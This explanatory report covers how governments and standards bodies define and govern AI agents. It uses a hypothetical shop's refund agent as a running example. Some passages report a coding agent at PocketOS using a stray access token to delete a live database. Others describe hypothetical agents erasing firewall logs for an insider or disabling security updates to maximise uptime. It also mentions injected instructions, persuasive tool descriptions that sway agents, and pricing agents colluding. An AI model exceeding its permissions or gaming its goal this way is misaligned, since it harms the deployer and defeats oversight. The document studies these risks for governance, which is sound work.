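# AI agents as a category for governance: definitions, levels of autonomy and the World Economic Forum's framework

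## What an AI agent is and how it differs from a chatbot

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools, with some independence from step-by-step instruction. A chatbot answers questions and leaves any action to the person who asked. Both usually run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, and the same model can be used in either. They differ in the software around the model and in the actions that software lets the model's output trigger. Public bodies define agents in different ways, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2026), gives a usable basic definition: at least one generative AI model, plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools for "a range of discretionary actions". Companies already use agents to write code, serve customers and process paperwork. People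 disagree about whether agents need their own rules.

The idea of an AI agent is much older than language models. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the term in computer science to the 1970s and describes the designs that followed. Deliberative agents reasoned over a symbolic representation of their surroundings, but engineers found it hard to turn the real world into symbols accurately and quickly enough. Reactive agents, which Rodney Brooks championed in the 1980s, instead used fixed rules to match each stimulus to a response, so they could act only in situations their designers had foreseen. Hybrids tried to combine the two. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a wave of excitement in the 1990s about agents as an imminent breakthrough. Language models are less limited by what designers foresee, because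 they can propose a next step for a situation described in ordinary words, even if nobody anticipated it. Models that use tools have developed rapidly since 2022. However, a language model may respond differently to two nearly identical cases that a hand-written rule would treat alike.

### One refund request, two systems

A hypothetical online shop that receives 1,000 refund requests a day could put a chatbot on its help page to explain the refund policy. It could instead install an agent that looks up the order, judges the claim, pays refunds of up to 100 euros on its own and passes larger ones to a person.

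A customer tells a shop's chatbot that a 64-euro kettle arrived cracked. The chatbot's software sends the message and the shop's policy to the model, which replies that damaged goods qualify for a refund within 30 days and provides the form. Nothing else happens until the customer fills in the form and an employee opens it, checks the order and pays the refund.

If the model writes "60 days" by mistake, the error can still cost the shop money. Air Canada had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave them wrong information about bereavement fares, a case Okoone's *Generative AI customer service creates a control problem* cites as a warning to executives. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for chatbot answers that merely sound like policy. But the error does harm only if a person believes the answer and acts on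 it, and the employee who opens the form may catch the mistake.

With the agent, the same message starts a loop:

1. The scaffold, which is the software that runs the loop, assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, a list of the available tools and the customer's message.
2. The model responds with a tool call, a request that other software do something. Here it names the order-lookup tool and supplies the order number. The model itself has touched nothing so far; it has only produced text in a set format.
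3. The scaffold recognizes the request, checks that the agent has permission to look up orders, runs the search and adds the result to the record: one kettle, 64 euros, delivered six days ago.
4. The scaffold sends the longer record back to the model, which now responds with a call to the payment tool: refund 64 euros.
5. The scaffold checks the amount against the 100-euro limit and passes the call on. The payment system sends the money, and its confirmation goes into the record.
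6. The model writes a message telling the customer that the refund is on its way. This output contains no tool call, so the scaffold delivers it and stops.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the same cycle, in which the agent "plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats" until it finishes or needs a person. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the usual ways for a run to end, including a reply without a tool call, an error and reaching a maximum number of turns. Without that maximum, a model that keeps requesting one more search would run up costs indefinitely.

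Nobody set the order of steps 2 to 4 in advance. If the lookup had shown two kettles on the order, the model might have asked the customer which one was cracked, or requested the delivery record first. If the kettle had cost 240 euros, the check in step 5 would have stopped the payment and put the case in an employee's queue.

Step 5 is also where a mistake first has consequences outside the system. Suppose the order record contains a note that the shop has already sent a replacement kettle, and the model's output doesn't take it into account. Up to step 4, the error is only text and can be deleted harmlessly. After step 5, the shop has lost 64 euros without anyone having read the output. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* gives a similar example of an agent offering a refund it should not. The error can also affect the rest of the run, because the payment confirmation enters the record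 as a fact and the model's later outputs build on it.

If 900 of the day's 1,000 requests fall under the limit and the agent wrongly pays one in a hundred of them, it makes nine bad refunds a day. The limit caps the loss at 900 euros a day, but only if it applies to the whole order. If it applied to each payment separately, the agent could make three 80-euro refunds on the same 240-euro kettle.

### The parts and who controls them

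The loop has five parts, and different organizations usually control them. Suppose a software company built the agent and sold it to the shop.

| Part | What it does | Who controls it in the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces replies and tool calls | The AI company that trained it |
| Scaffold | Runs the loop, assembles prompts, carries out checks | The software company that built the agent |
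| Tools | Look up orders, send payments, write to customers | The shop for its order database, a payment firm for payments |
| Memory | Holds the record of the run and any notes from earlier cases | The software company designs it; the shop decides which customer data go in |
| Permissions | Set which tools the agent may use, and within what limits | The shop, through settings that the scaffold or the tools enforce |

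Engineers increasingly call the scaffold a "harness". Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University, argues that it deserves as much attention as the model. Liu cites an early demonstration in which developers put GPT-3.5 inside a loop that let it revise its work. Its score on a set of coding tasks rose from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the newer GPT-4 scored in a single attempt. Scaffolds can also cause failures. If the refund agent crashes after sending a payment but before recording the confirmation, a restart may pay the customer twice. Liu therefore wants repeated calls to any tool that changes shared data to take effect only once.

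How reliably a limit holds depends on which of these parts enforces it. If the shop writes "never refund more than 100 euros" into the agent's instructions, the model has to follow them every time, even when a customer's message contains text designed to override them. The shop could instead build the limit into the scaffold or the payment tool, so that a larger payment fails whatever the model produces. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends the second approach wherever a fixed rule can express the limit.

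### Capability, autonomy and authority

Capability is what a system can do. If the payment tool accepts any amount, the refund agent can send 5,000 euros. Authority is what a system is permitted to do. The shop allows the agent to read orders, write to customers and pay up to 100 euros. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how and when to act, such as whether to ask for a photograph of the kettle or pay straight away.

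The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies that adopt agents, starts from the gap between an agent's capability and its authority. Organizations in the Forum's working group understood what an agent could do but struggled to define what it should be allowed to do. The Forum also counts the power to represent or commit an organization as authority. On that view, the refund agent uses authority when it promises a customer 64 euros, before any money moves.

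Autonomy and authority can vary independently. The shop could let its agent search every record in any order but only draft a recommendation for an employee, which would give it a good deal of autonomy and very little authority. In an earlier article, the World Economic Forum (2025) rated a robot vacuum cleaner as having medium autonomy and low authority, and contrasted it with a personal assistant that accesses sensitive data across several platforms and acts for its user. The Forum treats both properties as design choices, so the same model can have a wide remit in one product and a narrow one in another.

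IMDA combines capability and authority in the term "action-space", the range of actions open to an agent given its tools and permissions. This works as long as the permissions in the software match what the organization intends, which is not always the case. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) describes a case from late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing changes, had a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token, a kind of password, for the firm's cloud hosting in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The token made the agent capable of the deletion, but nothing in its task called for it.

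### Agents and fixed automation

Software has long moved money without human approval, and most of that software is not an agent. The Forum writes that "fully pre-scripted workflows are automation, not agents". For example, the shop could write a rule that pays a refund whenever the warehouse scans a returned parcel worth less than 100 euros. This rule would have the same authority to pay as the agent but no autonomy, because a programmer fixed every step.

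Using a language model does not by itself make a system an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which prewritten code determines the path and calls the model at set points, from agents, in which the model directs the path. By this definition, a script that uses a model to determine whether a message describes damage, then follows one of two branches, is a workflow. The boundary is gradual, so several authors grade systems by autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues describe a progression in which the model first picks a branch, then picks a tool and its inputs, then controls whether the loop continues, with people giving up some control at each stage. Commercial products often combine the two approaches by using an agent for particular steps in a fixed procedure.

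The Forum's test for a company choosing between them is whether it can define success without specifying every step. The returned parcel fails this test because the steps are obvious, and a script will handle them more predictably. An agent is better suited to cases involving cracked kettles, missing parcels or customers who misremember their order number, because nobody can list all the steps in advance.

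### Human oversight, providers and deployers

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts within limits while a person watches and can intervene. The shop uses both kinds of oversight. An employee approves each refund above 100 euros, and a supervisor follows the smaller ones on a screen and can pause the agent. The employee can prevent a bad refund, but the supervisor will usually notice one after the money has gone and can only stop the next. If the shop only audited last month's refunds, it would have neither kind of oversight, because nobody could step in while the agent was acting.

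The shop splits the work this way because checking all 1,000 requests, at three minutes each, would take 50 hours a day, and the agent would save little time. One of IMDA's four degrees of human involvement is much like the shop's arrangement, with the agent working alone except at critical steps such as a payment above a set amount. Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps choose whether each type of action is always allowed, needs approval or is blocked. Its coding product also has a mode in which the user approves a whole plan before the agent starts, instead of giving dozens of smaller approvals.

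The provider supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which the Forum calls the adopter, uses it. Here the software company is the provider and the shop is the deployer. If the shop had built the agent itself, it would be both. The supply chain also includes the developer of the language model. The European Union's AI Act classes this model as a general-purpose AI model because it can serve many tasks besides refunds. IMDA's map of the supply chain also includes the firms that host platforms and those that supply tools. A wrong refund of 64 euros could therefore result from a model that missed a note in the order record, a scaffold that ran the payment twice, a lookup tool that returned old data, or a shop that let its agent pay such claims without asking for a photograph.

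## How public bodies define AI agents and where the definitions conflict

AI agents have no widely adopted definition in law. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an explanatory page on the EU's main AI law, describes the term as "not legally defined" and "used colloquially for different kinds of artefacts". Regulators and international organizations have written their own working definitions, which conflict over how much a system must decide for itself to count as an agent, and over whether "agentic AI" means any agent or only several agents working together.

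### Four definitions side by side

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published an early definition of an AI agent in its 2022 standard on AI terminology, and the World Economic Forum cited that definition in a 2024 primer on agents. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, an OECD working paper from February 2026, defines both "AI agent" and "agentic AI". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection regulator for the EU's own institutions, defines both terms in TechSonar, its series on emerging technologies. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also defines both in a report of January 8, 2026.

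| Definition | What makes a system an AI agent | What makes it agentic AI | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO, 2022 | It is automated, senses and responds to its environment, and takes actions to achieve its goals | Not defined | Voluntary standard |
| OECD, February 2026 | It perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, uses tools as needed for specific goals, and adapts to changing inputs | Several coordinated agents divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over extended periods | None; a working paper |
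| EDPS, TechSonar | It is a single system that performs certain tasks autonomously | It coordinates several agents toward a larger objective | None; a technical description |
| ICO, January 2026 | It is software that carries out tasks with "varying levels of sophistication and automation" | It combines a large language model with other tools and can probably plan, reason, act and learn | None; early views |

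None of the four texts obliges anyone to use its wording, though a company could promise in a contract to follow the ISO standard. The EDPS (2026) describes its work on agentic AI as "technological foresight". The ICO states that its report is not guidance, as the legal blog Inside Privacy points out, and warns that marketing terms can differ from those in the scientific literature.

The word "agentic" causes the most confusion, because public bodies disagree on whether it requires several agents. The ICO counts a single language model with tools as agentic. PPC Land's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which the ICO works with three other UK regulators, also describes agentic AI without requiring several agents. Darous's *Agentic AI* (2026), an article for the French data protection authority, reports that Spain's data protection authority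 accepts "one or more agents". The OECD and the EDPS require several. Inria (2026), France's national computer science institute, found "orchestrated multi-agent collaboration" in all the definitions it compared. The European Commission writes only that people "sometimes" use the term for configurations of several agents, and that the term's relation to "AI agent" is still evolving.

### How the OECD built its definitions

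The OECD derived its definitions from existing ones. Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto collected definitions from academic and technical sources for the OECD, identified the features cited most often, and compared how each source described them. They then mapped these features to the OECD's definition of an AI system, which the Australian Government Architecture's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also uses for Australian agencies. Under that definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, in pursuit of explicit or implicit objectives. Those outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, and systems vary in autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

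The trade news site PPC Land reports exact counts, out of 18 sources, for three of the seven elements in this framework and a rough frequency for each of the other four. The right-hand column applies each element to the online shop's refund agent.

| Element | How often definitions of AI agents cite it | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 18 of 18 sources | Settle the claim under the shop's policy |
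| Outputs, usually actions | 18 of 18 sources | A lookup, a payment, a message |
| Autonomy | In most definitions | Pays up to 100 euros without asking |
| Influence on the environment | Frequently | Money leaves the shop's account |
| Adaptiveness | Frequently | Asks which kettle cracked if the order shows two |
| Inference | Frequently, but often only implied | Works out the next step from the record |
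| Data and input | 4 of 18 sources | The customer's message and the order record |

These counts show which features authors choose to mention, not which ones an agent needs. No agent could work without input, so the low figure for data probably means most authors take it for granted. The two features that every source cites also do little to distinguish agents from other software. A spam filter has an objective, keeping junk out of the inbox, and an output, the label it puts on each message. Autonomy distinguishes the refund agent from the spam filter better, but it is a matter of degree, and the OECD's phrase "a degree of autonomy" sets no minimum. The mapping does show that an agent has the same elements as any other AI system, which supports the argument that rules for AI systems already cover agents.

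The paper also separates autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, and even a thermostat has some. Agency involves setting its own goals, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategy. By these definitions, the refund agent has a fair amount of autonomy but very little agency, because the shop sets its goal and each case ends within minutes.

The OECD's summary of the paper, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, lists several differences between AI agents and agentic AI. Agentic AI coordinates multiple agents, breaks a task into parts and delegates them, works for longer, and operates in less predictable surroundings with little supervision. If the shop replaced its refund agent with a group of agents that handled all its dealings with suppliers for a season, the group would be agentic AI in the OECD's sense. One agent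 might forecast demand, another negotiate prices and a third place orders. But the OECD says only that the term "generally refers to" such systems, and it doesn't specify whether a system with only some of these features qualifies.

The OECD calls agentic AI a "socio-technical paradigm", meaning that nobody can understand such a system from the technology alone. Its value comes from dealing with other agents, people and institutions, so it has to coordinate, negotiate and respect social norms as well as complete tasks. The supplier group, for example, could get every price calculation right and still cause trouble by committing the shop to a contract that only its manager may sign, or by pressing a small supplier in a way that ends a long relationship. Testing each agent on its own would miss both problems. The OECD's description is therefore a good reason to study agents where they work,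 but it doesn't reliably distinguish agentic AI from other systems. The single refund agent also works among customers, employees and a payment firm, as did the Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about fares cost the airline money.

### Osmond and Jego's four charges

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven texts with developer documentation from six companies, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI. They concluded that none of the texts describes agentic AI accurately enough to regulate it. They charge the texts with four recurring errors:

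- **Anthropomorphism:** describing software as though it reasoned, judged and decided like a person.
- **Architectural conflation:** defining agentic AI by the number of agents, when what matters is a loop that calls tools.
- **The levels-of-autonomy fallacy:** treating autonomy as a matter of degree, when adding such a loop is a change in kind.
- **The learning-and-memory myth:** describing stored text as though the model itself were learning.

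The survey's sample weakens its general conclusion. By the survey's own account, four of the eleven texts don't define agentic AI: the EU AI Act, the G7 and OECD principles, the 2023 risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, and Singapore's 2020 framework. Two others are an academic working paper and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. The survey also leaves out the OECD's February 2026 paper, and it uses Singapore's general AI framework although the country now has one written for agents.

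Osmond and Jego object to anthropomorphism for a sensible reason. They want regulators to examine what an auditor can check, such as an agent's instructions, its access to tools and the code that runs its loop. They argue that a regulator who reads that agents make "judgment calls", a phrase they quote from a European Commission report, may try to govern an agent's judgment and neglect its permissions. In the refund example, the regulator might ask how well the agent assesses cracked kettles before asking whether the payment tool enforces the 100-euro limit.

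But the charge largely fails against the ICO, whose definition Osmond and Jego took partly from a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. The definition does contain the words "reason" and "learn", but elsewhere in the same report, the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* rules out consciousness and intent in agentic systems for the next two to five years, rejects treating them as legal entities, and explains that language models "predict text in a probabilistic manner". The ICO is also concerned about purposes "being too wide" because organizations may set them too broadly to cover everything an agent might do, but Osmond and Jego read this as a fear that an agent might broaden its own purpose. The ICO lists connections to unnecessary databases among the signs of a badly implemented system, so it already considers the engineering choices that Osmond and Jego want regulators to examine.

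An agent's instructions and tools do not strictly limit what it does, although Osmond and Jego write that they do. Software can enforce a limit on a tool, but a model might not follow an instruction. The ICO warns that agents may use personal information in ways their developers did not anticipate. This can happen without anything like human intent. The PocketOS coding agent, for instance, used a stray access token to delete a live database. Osmond and Jego could fairly blame the firm's access controls for that, but a regulator would still have reason to worry about actions that nobody planned.

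One objection to reserving "agentic" for groups of agents is that it leaves out a single agent with powerful tools. Osmond and Jego are right that the number of agents is a poor guide to danger, since one model that can write to a live database may do more damage than five that only exchange messages. But the EDPS and the OECD both cover the single agent under the term "AI agent". The objection is therefore a weak criticism of the EDPS, though a useful warning to people who draft laws. Single agents would be left out only if a legislature used "agentic AI" in this narrow sense and attached duties to that term alone. A single agent able to send 5,000 euros would then escape those duties.

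The government of New South Wales describes agents as adapting "continuously through learning", but in most deployed agents the model stays fixed, and the software saves text from earlier cases and adds it to later prompts. This saved text can change how the agent behaves, so Osmond and Jego are wrong to infer that rules requiring a fresh assessment whenever an agent "learns" would apply to a system that "has not changed at all". If the refund agent saved a mistaken note that kettles from one supplier always arrive cracked, it could pay every such claim the next day without any change to the model. The ICO reports a similar concern among stakeholders that one inaccurate item in an agent's memory could affect many decisions.

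Osmond and Jego blame these errors mainly on drafting without enough computer scientists and engineers. The OECD's paper is a counterexample, because it defines agentic AI as several coordinated agents even though more than 190 experts attended a workshop on it and its contributors included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi.

Osmond and Jego themselves define an agent as an autonomous system that works toward set goals by "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". It uses tools, external systems and other agents, needs minimal human intervention once its objectives are set, and adapts to human feedback while "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". "Perceiving" and "planning" are the kind of words they criticize in other definitions. The requirement to operate within instructions is a bigger problem because, read literally,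 it excludes any agent that ignores them, so a law using this definition might not apply to the failures it was written to prevent. NIST's 2026 definition, a generative model plus scaffolding software that gives it tools, avoids both problems and names the parts that an auditor would inspect.

### Four borderline cases

Four example systems make the differences easier to see. The first is a chatbot that can search the web before it answers. The second is a script that asks a model whether a message describes damage and then follows one of two fixed branches, one of which pays a refund. The third is the refund agent. In the fourth, the shop divides the refund agent's work among three cooperating agents, which read the claim, check the order and make the payment.

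| System | ISO | OECD | EDPS | ICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | Agent, on a broad reading | Unclear | Unclear | Agentic AI, on a broad reading |
| Script that calls a model | Agent | Probably neither | Unclear | Agent; perhaps agentic AI |
| Refund agent | Agent | AI agent | AI agent | Agentic AI |
| Three cooperating agents | Each one is an agent | Several AI agents; perhaps agentic AI | Agentic AI | Agentic AI |

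The chatbot is a hard case because it uses a tool but changes nothing for the customer. The European Commission's description would probably include the chatbot, since it counts a function call (another name for a tool call) as an action that may interact with the environment. Darous favors a stricter test, under which a system is agentic if it can take action and modify the state of its surroundings. A search that only retrieves a page would fail that test. The stricter test fits the ordinary idea of a chatbot better and marks the point at which an error can do harm before anyone has read it. But a chatbot that put a customer's name and medical complaint into a search query would disclose them to another company without modifying any record.

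The script raises the opposite problem, because it can move money but has almost no choice about how. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Minding Mindful Machines* notes that the broadest sense of "AI agent" includes systems that follow fixed rules. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD)'s *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal, which also seems to cover the script. Among industry definitions, Anthropic's excludes the script as a workflow, but OpenAI's is broader and might include it: "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", as quoted by Lassiter and Bent. Excluding the script makes sense if the aim is to regulate unpredictable sequences of actions. It is harder to defend if the aim is to prevent wrong payments, because a model that misclassifies a late-delivery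 complaint as a damage report can cost the shop 64 euros in either system.

The refund agent counts as an agent under all four definitions. The ICO would also class it as "agentic AI", but the OECD and the EDPS would class it only as an "AI agent". A manager who read both the ICO's report and the OECD's paper could therefore reach conflicting conclusions about whether the shop uses agentic AI.

The three cooperating agents do the same job with the same 100-euro limit, but the EDPS would call them "agentic AI" rather than an "AI agent" because they divide the work. The OECD's label is less certain, because the agents coordinate but finish a simple task in minutes. The ICO's warning about "cascading hallucinations", in which one agent passes plausible but false information to others, gives some support for treating groups as a separate category. If the agent that checks orders wrongly reported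 that no replacement kettle had been sent, the payment agent could treat that as fact. But a single agent can have the same problem when one wrong entry in its record affects every later step.

### How much turns on the wording

These definitions currently have little legal effect. None of the four is binding, and the European Commission considers the AI Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model sufficient to cover agents. The ICO holds organizations responsible for how they use personal data whether or not they call the software an agent, so the shop can't avoid a duty under data protection law by renaming its refund agent a workflow.

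The wording would matter much more if a law attached duties to one of these labels. Suppose a law required companies to register all "agentic AI". Under the ICO's definition, the shop would have to register its refund agent and perhaps its search chatbot. Under the EDPS's definition, it would have to register neither of these, but it would have to register a group of agents that only drafted product descriptions. Bent's *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (2025) warns that policymakers may rely on obsolete or incomplete definitions if researchers don't settle on clear ones.

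Statistics on the use of agents already depend on how agents are defined. PPC Land reports that about half of respondents to a Stack Overflow survey of software developers use AI agents at work or plan to. The survey defined agents as software that can operate with "minimal to no direct human intervention". A developer whose agent needs approval for every change might reasonably answer no, although the OECD's "degree of autonomy" could include that agent. The OECD's paper calls for indicators that compare the adoption of agents and reported incidents across countries, which will work only if the countries count the same systems.

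None of the four definitions mentions authority, although the World Economic Forum includes it in its own classification. A legislature could name the relevant permission directly, for instance by regulating any software that can send money without a person's approval. That rule would cover the refund agent, the script and the three cooperating agents, but not the search chatbot. It would also cover the shop's simple program for refunding returned parcels, which uses no AI. To exclude that program, the rule would need a second condition, such as that a model's output determines whether the payment is sent. If the rule applied only when the model also chose the steps leading to the payment, it would exclude the script too.

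## The case for treating agents as a category of their own

Supporters of a separate category for agents need a workable definition, but they also have to show that existing rules suit agents badly. Rules for chatbots mostly concern what a system tells people. Controls on ordinary payment software depend on a programmer having fixed every step, and a company's controls on its staff depend on people being able to explain their decisions and wanting to keep their jobs. None of these fits the online shop's refund agent well, because it sends money, works out its own steps and has no job to lose.

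Researchers raised the issue before agents were common. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Chan and colleagues urged people to anticipate the harms early, because economic and military incentives to build such systems were strong and new algorithmic systems often met few regulatory barriers. They added that people remain responsible for preventing harm even if software has some agency. *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, a 2026 article by Signé and Yee Amezaga for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, outlined how agents strain existing governance models and what practical oversight should look like.

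### Acting without fixed steps

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) says that an agent's permissions directly determine how much risk it can introduce. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote this guidance with five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

In one of their scenarios, a company uses an agent to install software patches and gives it broad write access to the file system. An insider who is not on the IT team asks the agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it does, and evidence that investigators might need disappears. Rules about offensive or misleading content would not help, since both the request and the reply could be polite. In this pattern, which security engineers call a "confused deputy", someone with few permissions gets a system with more permissions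 to act for them. A warehouse employee with no access to the shop's payment system could try the same thing by asking the refund agent to reimburse a friend.

The shop's fixed rule for returned parcels also sends money, but nobody wrote down the agent's steps. The cyber agencies list underspecified objectives among the features that distinguish agentic systems, along with autonomous action, goal-directed behavior and long-term planning. A tester can try both branches of a two-branch script, but an agent that picks one of five tools at each of six steps has 15,625 possible sequences, before counting the different amounts and order numbers it might put into each call.

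Some of those sequences may meet the stated goal in a way that the person who set it would reject. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximize a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require reboots. If the shop told its refund agent to close complaints quickly, the agent might pay doubtful claims because customers who get their money rarely write back.

This argument gets weaker as a company narrows the agent's choices. IMDA's framework for agentic AI includes a case study from Bank of Singapore, whose agents extract information from clients' financial documents and draft memos on the source of their wealth. The agents run only when a set workflow triggers them, and people make all the decisions about clients. A law that applied to everything called "agentic" would still cover these agents, even though they have much less freedom than the refund agent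 and can't pay anyone.

### Acting on someone's behalf

An agent also works for somebody, and economists and lawyers have long studied what can go wrong in that relationship. In economics, the principal-agent problem arises because the person who delegates a task, the principal, can't see everything the agent knows or does. The common law of agency addresses this by imposing duties on human agents toward their principals. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt applies both the economics and the law to AI agents and identifies difficulties with hidden information, discretion, loyalty and further delegation.

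The refund agent has information hidden from the shop's manager, because its record includes the note about a replacement kettle and the manager sees only a list of payments. It has discretion because an instruction to settle reasonable claims doesn't specify what to do about a customer whose third kettle this year has cracked. If the agent also delegated the checking of the customer's photograph to another company's agent, the shop might know nothing about how that second agent works or who answers for its mistakes.

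Loyalty seems a weaker comparison, since the refund agent has no use for the money. But other people can turn an agent away from its principal's interests. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. If the shop let its agent book a courier to collect broken kettles, a courier with a persuasive tool description might win the work from a cheaper one, and the shop would lose money even though the agent had no motive of its own.

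The usual remedies also work less well. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, notes in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that bonuses, monitoring and punishment "assume understandable actions and human-paced decision-making". The shop can't withhold a bonus from its refund agent, and replacing the software has no deterrent effect on the next version. Kolt argues that monitoring might fail too if agents operate at unprecedented speed and scale or take surprising actions. At 900 small refunds a day, though, a supervisor could still inspect a useful sample.

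Penalties also still influence the people and companies behind an agent. A fine would give the shop a reason to lower the agent's limit or change its software supplier. The comparison with human agents therefore supports new duties for providers and deployers, as Chan and colleagues' emphasis on human responsibility suggests, but gives no reason to hold the software itself responsible. The ITU describes one such proposal, a safe harbor that would reduce liability for deployers who log and disclose what their agents do. This would give the shop a financial reason to keep the full record of each run, which would reduce the problem of hidden information.

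### Persistence and interaction

Agents can keep working after the person who started them has stopped paying attention. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that agents can now work autonomously for hours. This makes them harder to evaluate, because an agent's answer to one question shows little about what it will do on the fiftieth step of a task. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* (Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues, 2026) argues that many existing evaluation practices are a poor fit for systems that act autonomously over time and pursue open-ended goals.

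Persistence also affects security. The cyber agencies describe a customer-support agent much like the shop's, which sorts requests and looks up account information. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier, gives it broad access and checks its permissions only at startup. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent still relies on the old permission decisions. The attacker can therefore use sensitive account functions and then reach neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds.

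Ordinary programs can also hold outdated permissions, but an agent makes the problem worse because an attacker can use plain language to request combinations of actions that no programmer planned. Memory adds another risk. IMDA considers persistent memory a concern when an agent handles sensitive data, since the agent can store data from one session and use it in another. A customer who returned a product for medical reasons might find that detail in the agent's reply to a later, unrelated complaint.

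The last argument is that agents can cause problems when they interact. In an example from IMDA, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Each follows its own goal, but the customer is promised a refund and then refused it. Pricing agents at different companies might also observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones without any instruction to collude. Researchers have already studied this pattern in simpler pricing algorithms.

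The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which draws on a 2026 workshop with Brookings, warns that interactions between agents from different developers and operators create system-level risks that current frameworks are not equipped to handle. IMDA is more cautious, noting that researchers are still studying how far groups of agents create qualitatively different risks. The argument applies little to a single refund agent that deals only with people. It would apply more strongly if customers had their own agents, which could file claims in bulk and reword them until the shop's agent paid.

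### What the agent instruments ask for

Governments have accepted enough of this case to issue documents specifically about agents. Singapore's digital ministry launched IMDA's framework on January 22, 2026. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. In the US, NIST launched its initiative on February 17, and the cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on May 1. A week later, China's Cyberspace Administration, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued guidelines on agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

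| Instrument | Main additions to rules for chatbots | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | An identity for each agent, limits on tools, approval at set points and tests of whole runs | No; it is guidance |
| Joint cyber guidance | Low-risk tasks only, permission checks for each request and prior approval of high-impact actions | No; it is security advice |
| China's guidelines | Tools to block agents and recover from their actions, and standards for connecting agents | Not directly; they support mandatory standards in some sectors |
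| NIST's initiative | Work on agent identity, security tests and shared protocols | No; it will produce voluntary guidelines |

Identity is one requirement that an ordinary chatbot hardly needs, since it doesn't log in to a payment system. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity, linking it to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and recording whether it acts independently or for a particular user. The cyber agencies also want a registry of trusted agents, with access denied to any agent missing from it. With these records, the shop could tell whether its refund agent, an employee or an agent working for that employee had sent a payment. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* describes a broader proposal for agent IDs that users and auditors could check.

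Permissions depend on identity. As a rule of thumb, IMDA says a person should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Under that rule, an agent acting for the warehouse employee could not send refunds. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, strictly limits the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential listing the employee records the agent may use and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The agent works with reference codes and never receives salary figures or bank details, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing them.

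The cyber agencies go further on approvals. They advise that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. A request to delete logs should wait for human review, which would have stopped the patching agent from erasing the firewall records. Dayos, another company in IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It proposes fixes for another 30%, which an engineer must approve, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

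The agencies' strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A 64-euro refund may be low-risk, but the refund agent also reads names, addresses and order histories, which a cautious security officer could reasonably object to. Taken literally, the recommendation would rule out many customer-service agents, even those with small payment limits.

IMDA also recommends testing an agent's actions as well as its answers, by checking whether it called the right tools in the right order, with the right permissions and inputs. In the shop's case, a tester would confirm that the refund agent looked up the order before paying and that it paid only once. A tester who checked only the final message, as in a chatbot test, might pass the agent because the message politely confirms a refund. IMDA recommends repeating the tests, because the same input can lead to different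 actions. The cyber agencies would vary the agent's level of autonomy and add or remove other agents to see whether its behavior changes.

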